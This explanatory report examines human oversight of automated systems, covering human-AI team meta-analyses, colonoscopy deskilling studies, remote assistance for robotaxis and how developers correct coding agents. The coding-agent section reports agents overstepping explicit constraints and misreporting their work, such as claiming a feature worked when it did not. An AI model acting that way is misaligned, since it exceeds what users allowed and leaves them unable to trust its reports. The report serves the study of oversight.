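In 1985 Woods wrote that people and machines with partly different expertise could do better together than either could alone. McCarthy thought this a laudable goal but found few measured examples. In one, from chemistry, chemists were right about 66% of the time, a machine-learning system was right 72% of the time, and the system was right about 76% of the time when human intuition guided its data-gathering.

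In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On the measures the experiments used, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

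When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and the same design for different tasks:

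| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column shows what a pair could theoretically achieve if the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent and the person always knew which of the two to believe. People came close to this with the birds. With the hotel reviews, where they were barely better than chance, they overruled the AI often enough to lose four points, although they could in principle have gained fifteen.

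The nurse study is consistent with the gain in bird classification, because Vaccaro and colleagues compare averages over whole tasks, while Morey and colleagues separate the cases by how wrong the AI was. The people who classified birds may also have followed the AI into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, and a score of 90% would not show this.

#### Newer systems

Taken alone, the 2024 result is a poor guide to current AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used programs that sort things into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall loss or gain. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, pairs seemed to do slightly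 better than the stronger party (*g* = 0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. They again found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so the evidence for this loss comes from a small part of the total. The loss shrinks to *g* = −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

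Both analyses probably make pairs look slightly worse than they are. They compare each pair with the higher of two measured scores, and when scores are noisy, the higher one tends to be partly luck. The newer analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear some time after the experiments, so many of its pairs must have included models that companies have since replaced. Stronger models could change the result either way, because they give people better help but are also harder for a person to improve on.

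AI agents searched for the papers, judged which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, with what Vaccaro and colleagues describe as minimal human involvement. The researchers steered the work before the run by fixing the criteria and the coding scheme, and they checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers. The disagreements were over papers whose text the second agent couldn't get.

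The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. This result need not conflict with the nurse study, because explanations can raise average performance by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, without helping them notice when it is wrong. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

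They also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. People and AI can also give separate opinions, which are then combined. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out. This requires opinions that are at least partly independent, and a nurse's opinion is less independent after seeing the red bar. A hospital could ask nurses to rate the patient before they see the prediction, but none of the four conditions in the nurse study tested this.

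### Colonoscopy without the software

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer use, and colonoscopy offers a way to check whether this happens with AI. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards.

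Budzyń and colleagues published the Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They looked back at examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists in four centres had done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, when they used the software for some patients, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives these figures and a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

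The fall may have other causes, because nobody assigned the endoscopists to work with or without AI. The review lists gradual trends, the season and changes in the mix of patients. The mix can matter a great deal. In the Norwegian study, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

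Budzyń and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences and got an odds ratio of 0.69, meaning the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the adjustment made the association slightly stronger. That makes it less likely that recorded differences between patients caused the fall, but the adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

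### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics in Norway between 2021 and 2025. Each of them worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, because this doesn't require a laboratory result. The drawback is that endoscopists estimate the size themselves. The share of examinations with at least one such polyp was:

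| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. For experienced endoscopists, whom the Polish study had also examined, the odds ratio after the software's removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a sizeable one, since an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a moderate loss is compatible with both studies.

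The studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. One possible cause is that endoscopists leave some of the searching to the software, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that their eyes moved less when they used it. If so, they might start searching properly again within weeks of stopping. For most of its experienced endoscopists, the trial averaged results across at least 100 examinations, so it could have missed a brief dip at the start.

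The experienced Norwegians may also have largely ignored the software, which would have made them unlikely to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists disliked its sound signal. For these reasons, the trial is only a partial failure to replicate the Polish result.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study closer to the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection rates in examinations without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Endoscopists who were good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones showed no significant change. But the study ran for three years, long enough for ordinary practice to make up for a loss. The case for lasting harm to experienced endoscopists therefore rests mainly on the Polish comparison. The evidence for a temporary loss is somewhat better, because the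 Norwegian trial wasn't designed to detect one.

### Learning with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced colleague could lose. The inexperienced Norwegians clearly benefited while the software was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep the gain after the software was removed. At first sight, they kept more than half of it: their rate was 36.3% after removal, compared with 31.9% at the start.

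Most of that apparent gain comes from who did the examinations. Three of the seven endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If each of the seven had kept their original rate, the group's figure would still have risen to 35.8%, because those who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations. The researchers' model, which adjusts for differences between endoscopists, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no change. A simple before-and-after percentage can mislead in the same way, in either direction, in any study of this kind, including the Polish one.

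The software helped the trainees find polyps but apparently didn't teach them to find more on their own. This is uncertain, because they had about 17 months of additional practice between the first and last phases. That practice should have raised their detection rate, but using the software could have slowed their learning enough to cancel out the gain.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from Poland. Endoscopists who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later, independent work than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six people, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign more beginners to learn with or without the software,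 then have all of them work without it.

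## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants, people in distant offices who help a car when its software is unsure what to do. The assistants work paid shifts and their help is logged, so a company can count it exactly. Few of these counts are public, so outsiders have to rely on staffing figures, official filings and what happened one Saturday in San Francisco when the assistants couldn't keep up.

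### How a car gets help

California treats remote driving and remote assistance as different jobs. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from outside the car. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal, but doesn't drive it. In a reply to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, the truck company Aurora (2026) compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

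Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described its procedure in its own reply to Markey:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when the software could confidently go on without help.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
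3. The software stays in control of the car while the assistant looks. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
4. Otherwise the assistant sends advice, on average within seconds of the request.
5. The software follows the advice, delays it or rejects it. The assistant returns to the pool and may hear from a different car next.

Waymo's assistants don't watch cars between requests. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do well, but it also means they haven't seen what led up to each request.

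The software's ability to reject advice is meant as a safeguard. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The safeguard works when the car's sensors contradict the assistant, but it may not help when the car sends a request because its software can't interpret what the sensors detect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a request asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed, and human drivers passed the bus too.

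The wrong answer in Austin can't fully explain Waymo's trouble with school buses, since Waymo had already recalled its software over a defect that could make its cars pass the buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), US regulators reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

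Some companies also let staff move a car directly. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, can take over as a last resort and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### Cruise's cars in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. Soon afterwards, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

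Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average. He thought this was already so low that reducing it further wouldn't save much money. According to Gizmodo, the company then told the broadcaster CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, which is within the newspaper's range. But according to Teslarati, Vogt said the newspaper's figure measured how often cars started a session. Cruise said cars often did so proactively, so a session didn't always mean a car was stuck.

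Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The newspaper's ratio of workers to cars is 22 to 30 times as high, but both could be right, because most of the people who keep a taxi fleet running aren't remote assistants.

Cruise's figures are also consistent with each other. If 15 cars each need help 2% of the time, one assistant is busy 30% of the time. If 20 cars each need help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. At an average speed of 10 miles per hour, which is a guess, a session every 4.5 miles would last about 30 to 65 seconds. So the cars needed help often, but a person was involved for only a small part of the driving.

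### Waymo's 70 assistants

In February 2026, Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the assistants work in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely American.

Waymo's ratio of one assistant per 43 cars includes cars that are charging or parked. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty. At an average of 15 miles per hour, also a guess, that is about 23 moving cars per assistant. This is fairly close to Cruise's one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, if Cruise counted only cars on the road.

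The ratio also depends on whether it counts people on duty or people on the payroll. To keep 70 assistants on duty around the clock, a company needs nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars. That count excludes the mechanics, cleaners and field crews, who do work that a taxi driver might otherwise do or arrange.

None of this shows how often Waymo's cars need help. If each assistant answered one request a minute, the cars would get an answer about every six miles of driving, or every 57 miles if each assistant answered one every ten minutes. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, but it treats the rate as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose their rates.

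The senator's staff also worry about the delay in sending signals overseas. This seems a weaker point, partly because the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Waymo puts the one-way delay at about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centres. That difference would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to an assistant who takes several seconds to read and answer a question.

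### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant first and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission its account of the day, and the city's transport agency answered in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

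| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

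A simple calculation suggests why a pool of assistants that is ample on most days can be too small on a day like this. Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars, and each car needs help 1% of the time. On average, 30 cars need help at once, and if their needs are independent, the number will hardly ever go above 50. Now suppose a power cut raises the share to 10% for 829 cars, the number Waymo had in the affected area at some point that day. About 105 cars then need help at once, and a queue forms even though nearly three-quarters of the fleet is unaffected. The percentages are invented, and the real limit may have been lower than 70 because assistants can answer only the kinds of request their certificates cover.

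The queue also created new problems. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam, since it can matter which car moves first.

City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo to get the stopped cars moved. Dispatchers called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, heard Waymo apologise and attribute the slow hotline partly to the surge in requests from cars. Dispatchers had had similar trouble in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, they spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

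#### Whether the cars needed the answers

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and that determining whether a car had needed help would require an expert review of each case.

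The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and was now revising them. On this account, the power cut revealed a limit on how much autonomy Waymo allowed the cars. NASA may likewise have managed its Mars rovers more closely than it needed to. Waymo's account is plausible, but assistants confirmed an unknown number of the 7,000 crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

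Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can take cars out of service if necessary. Zoox's approach keeps the human check but leaves fewer taxis on the street, while Waymo's relies more on the software.

Neither approach proves that a fleet could cope with a worse emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights, so marking an area as blacked out may not help much.

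### What a low ratio proves

A low ratio of assistants to cars limits how much of the driving people can be doing. If there are 23 moving cars for every assistant, and an assistant deals with one car at a time, people can be attending to at most about 4% of the driving. They also can't be preventing most collisions, because their answers take seconds and a driver may have only a fraction of a second to brake. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. Assistants may have contributed by guiding cars away from awkward places, but the software must deserve most of the credit for the driving itself.

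But a taxi service can depend on remote assistants even if its cars rarely need them. Suppose only one trip in a hundred depended on an assistant's answer. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week in early 2026, so without assistants its cars would get stranded about 4,000 times a week. A taxi company couldn't operate like that in a busy city.

The rare requests can also affect safety, though often that of people outside the car. Aurora says its trucks will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. In San Francisco, however, assistants answered slowly and some cars waited at junctions, which was cautious for the people inside but bad for whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

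The staffing ratio is good evidence that the cars do nearly all the driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo could safely operate without the assistants. The ratio is also partly a business decision, because a company can improve it by employing fewer assistants and letting cars wait longer for help, without changing the software.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, people used California's disengagement reports to compare self-driving companies. Companies with a permit to test cars in the state had to report each year how many miles the cars had driven autonomously and how often someone or something had switched off the autonomous mode. By the California State Assembly's definition, a disengagement happened when the technology failed or when safety required a person to take over. There are several reasons not to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

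The companies had to judge when safety required a takeover. A careful test driver who takes over early produces more disengagements than a bold one in the same car. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for abolishing the reports says that they covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. This description is broader than the Assembly's, so official accounts differ on what counted as a disengagement. Anyone who counts interventions in software research also has to decide which ones to include.

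Companies also tested in different places. One that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in central San Francisco, even with identical software. The rule also covered only test permits, so the figures excluded driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. As Waymo moved from testing to running a taxi service, the figures left out more of its driving.

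The reports also left out most of the work of remote assistants. The autonomous mode stays on when an assistant sends advice, so there is no disengagement to report. A company whose cars requested help every five miles, as Cruise's did, could still report no disengagements.

This may partly explain a discrepancy that Senator Edward J. Markey's office raised in its letter to the companies. A former Waymo remote operator told Reuters in 2021 that they had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo reported only 21 disengagements for 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The operator may have been counting requests that fell outside the legal definition or came from cars outside California. Markey's office considers the gap unexplained.

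In April 2026, California replaced the disengagement reports with new ones, which companies with a deployment permit must also file. Among other things, they cover system failures that make a test driver take over and what the state calls vehicle immobilisations. A vehicle immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The state also tightened the rules for remote staff. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and remote assistants must hold a valid driving licence, which can be foreign.

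The immobilisation reports should be easier to compare, because deciding whether somebody had to move a car takes less judgement than deciding whether safety required a takeover. But they won't show how often cars depend on advice. Of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut, at most about 64 ended with someone retrieving the car, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The other stops wouldn't count under the new definition, including any that lasted until an assistant answered.

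## Corrections by users of coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. Its users mostly have to notice problems themselves, whereas a remote assistant for driverless taxis waits for a car to request help. Users then type a correction in plain language. Hundreds of developers have published their session logs, so outsiders can count how often people step in, which they can't do for Waymo's cars.

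### Tracing who wrote each line

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records what they and their agents do and publishes the log alongside the code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The Stanford researchers keep expanding the collection, which by September 2026 contained more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions.

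The logs also show who wrote which lines. When developers are satisfied with a set of changes, they save it to the project's permanent history as a commit. Baumann and colleagues traced the lines in three steps:

1. They took the files as they stood before the agent began and tagged every line as old.
2. They replayed the agent's edits in order and compared each file before and after every edit. They tagged the lines that an edit introduced as the agent's.
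3. They compared the result with the files the developer committed, to see which of the agent's lines had survived.

Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. People deleted nearly 30%, and the agents overwrote about 8%, typically because a user had told them to redo something. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had reappeared elsewhere in another form, and 92 had left no trace in the commit.

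A deleted line isn't always a mistake, since a developer may request a draft just to see whether an idea works. But the survival rate is probably too high, because Entire never publishes the log if a developer gives up on a session and commits nothing, so the worst sessions are missing. The researchers also included only the 48% of sessions that they could clearly match to a commit. The survival rate was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, from April 2026. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled, so the two figures describe different groups of developers.

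### What a commit leaves out

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in roughly half of all turns (a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response), about as often as in other sessions. Anyone who read only the project's history would miss these corrections and conclude that the agent had worked alone.

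An agent's share of a commit is its surviving lines divided by all committed lines, so a correction typed into the chat doesn't count as a human contribution. When an engineer working with billing records told her agent to stop rounding off fractions of a cent, the agent rewrote the calculation, and the new lines counted as the agent's. If she had deleted a third of its code, its share would still have been 100%, because the deleted lines would have dropped out of both numbers. In vibe-coding sessions, 65% of the agents' lines survived, so the agents wrote about 1,000 lines for every 650 they had in a commit, and a person usually decided which ones to keep.

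Commit histories can also omit the agent's work. In a quarter of sessions, people wrote every committed line and used the agent to explain existing code, look for errors or manage versions. If an agent finds the cause of a bug and the user types the fix, the history shows only the user's work.

Baumann and colleagues define "vibe coding" only by who wrote the code, although the name suggests a carefree user. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites fieldwork by Huang and colleagues, who suggest that experienced developers rarely vibe code because they don't trust what an agent produces in one go. They steer it repeatedly and edit the results. The two findings are compatible because they use the term differently. A developer who dictates every detail but never edits a file is vibe coding by Baumann and colleagues' definition, but is doing more or less the opposite in Huang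 and colleagues' sense.

The researchers used a language model to sort the dataset's sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who sticks to one goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent pursues it. Nitpickers were the largest group in vibe-coding sessions, at 36.7%. The exact share is uncertain because the model's labels matched the researchers' in 69 of 100 test sessions, and because the researchers instructed it to prefer "expert nitpicker" to "other" if the user made specific technical demands.

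Users didn't save much effort by having the agent write everything. They typed more per committed line in these vibe-coding sessions than in sessions where they wrote part of the code, although this comparison leaves out the time they spent writing code themselves. Their corrections also missed some security weaknesses. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits people wrote alone.

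### What counts as a correction

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%, which together make up about half of all turns. Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work as pushback. Their definition of a correction includes changing the requirements midway, which is steering but isn't evidence that the agent made a mistake.

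A small language model classified the messages as pushback or not, and its labels matched the researchers' on 79 of 100 test messages. If its error rate was the same in the full dataset, the true share could be between about 25% and 67%. It would be near either end only if almost all the errors were of one kind, either missed pushback or other messages mislabeled as pushback.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found a much lower figure using some of the same data. They searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the first version of SWE-chat, for breakdowns that a developer had visibly objected to. In command-line sessions, which is how SWE-chat's developers mostly work, they found about one breakdown per 20 user messages. They counted each breakdown once, even if it took the developer several messages to resolve, and discarded nearly half of the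 candidates because the logs didn't support them well enough. Their figure is therefore closer to a measure of corrective work, while the Stanford figure is closer to a measure of all steering during the run. Neither includes problems that developers quietly fixed by hand.

In 38% of the breakdowns, the agent violated an explicit constraint, for example by turning a small database change into a much larger one. In 23%, it misreported its own work, such as by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. Ambiguous instructions were a cause in only 15% of cases, while in 36% the agent didn't follow a clear instruction. In nine out of ten breakdowns, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Only 11 out of 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse.

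Only 9.3% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. These percentages follow largely from the method, so they are weak evidence that agents rarely notice their own errors. Tang and colleagues looked for problems that a developer had objected to, so an agent that fixed an error before anyone complained would mostly not appear in the data.

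They also found that breakdowns fell by about 0.1 per message per year between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may be due to a shift toward command-line sessions, which had less than half as many breakdowns per message as sessions inside a code editor. In the Stanford data, the rates of pushback and interruption stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026. The agents may still have improved if users moved on to harder tasks, as the law of stretched systems would predict.

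### How experience changes the way users step in

Anthropic can study many more sessions than outside researchers can, though nobody outside the company can check the data. By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

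The two trends are compatible if experienced users have changed how they supervise. A newcomer who reviews every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and so seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong.

The trends may also reflect who becomes an experienced user. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have interrupted more from the start. The company adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

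Not every interruption is a correction. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 of them by reason, and the most common were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

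In their own accounts, developers put more weight on the agent's errors. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, as very or extremely demanding. Bainbridge described much the same pattern in industrial plants.

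Some of the best evidence that steering is shrinking comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model, the harness and the employees' skill could all have contributed. But the intervention figure covers all sessions, not just the hardest tasks, so if staff had started using the agent for more small jobs, it would have fallen even with no improvement in the agent.

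#### How often agents ask

Users can watch an agent less closely if it asks when it is unsure, as Waymo's cars do. The two main sources disagree on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic reports that it does, and that it asks over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

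Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. The Stanford researchers illustrate clarification with a tool that Claude Code uses to present questions, and they seem to have counted uses of that tool. Claude's list of reasons for stopping is broader and includes offering a choice between approaches, requesting a password and seeking approval. An agent can do all of these in an ordinary sentence at the end of its turn, without using that tool. The studies also cover different users and months. What share of problems agents notice themselves will remain unclear until somebody applies one definition to both sets of sessions.

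### What the user's expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

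Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task in hand, on a five-point scale. Job titles didn't matter. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce. After adjusting for differences in the type and value of the work, among other things, the company found these results:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
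|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate. Intermediates and experts differed by at most five percentage points, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help almost as much as expertise. Coding professionally also made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

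These comparisons are limited because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was that tests passed. A user who asks Claude to run the tests will look more expert and is more likely to get a verified success, even if the code is no better. Another sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so experts make good corrections partly by definition. However, novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence such as passing tests, so the gap is unlikely to come entirely from who asks for tests.

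Two other studies provide some independent evidence. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) and measured experience by a developer's role in the project. Core developers reviewed the agents' work more deeply and were more successful at getting it merged, while peripheral developers tended to merge changes before anyone had fully verified them. But core developers usually also have more say over what gets merged.

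*Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well users' behaviour predicts success in 2,774 SWE-chat sessions. A baseline using developers' past success explained 6.3% of the variation in session success. Adding ten traits of how people worked with the agent explained at most another 3.4 percentage points. Developers who gave the agent specific, bounded tasks did better. Those who supplied a lot of evidence about errors did worse, perhaps because people paste in error messages when a session is already going badly. A language model scored the sessions' success, and noise in those scores makes any real effect of behaviour look smaller. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users' skill is the main cause of a session's success or failure. The researchers found no clear sign that developers changed their habits over successive sessions.

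### Why good instructions make an agent look more autonomous

In Anthropic's June study, a typical message from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, while one from an expert led to 12. Someone who judged autonomy by how long the agent works between messages would conclude that the experts had a much more autonomous agent, even though both groups might have been using the same model.

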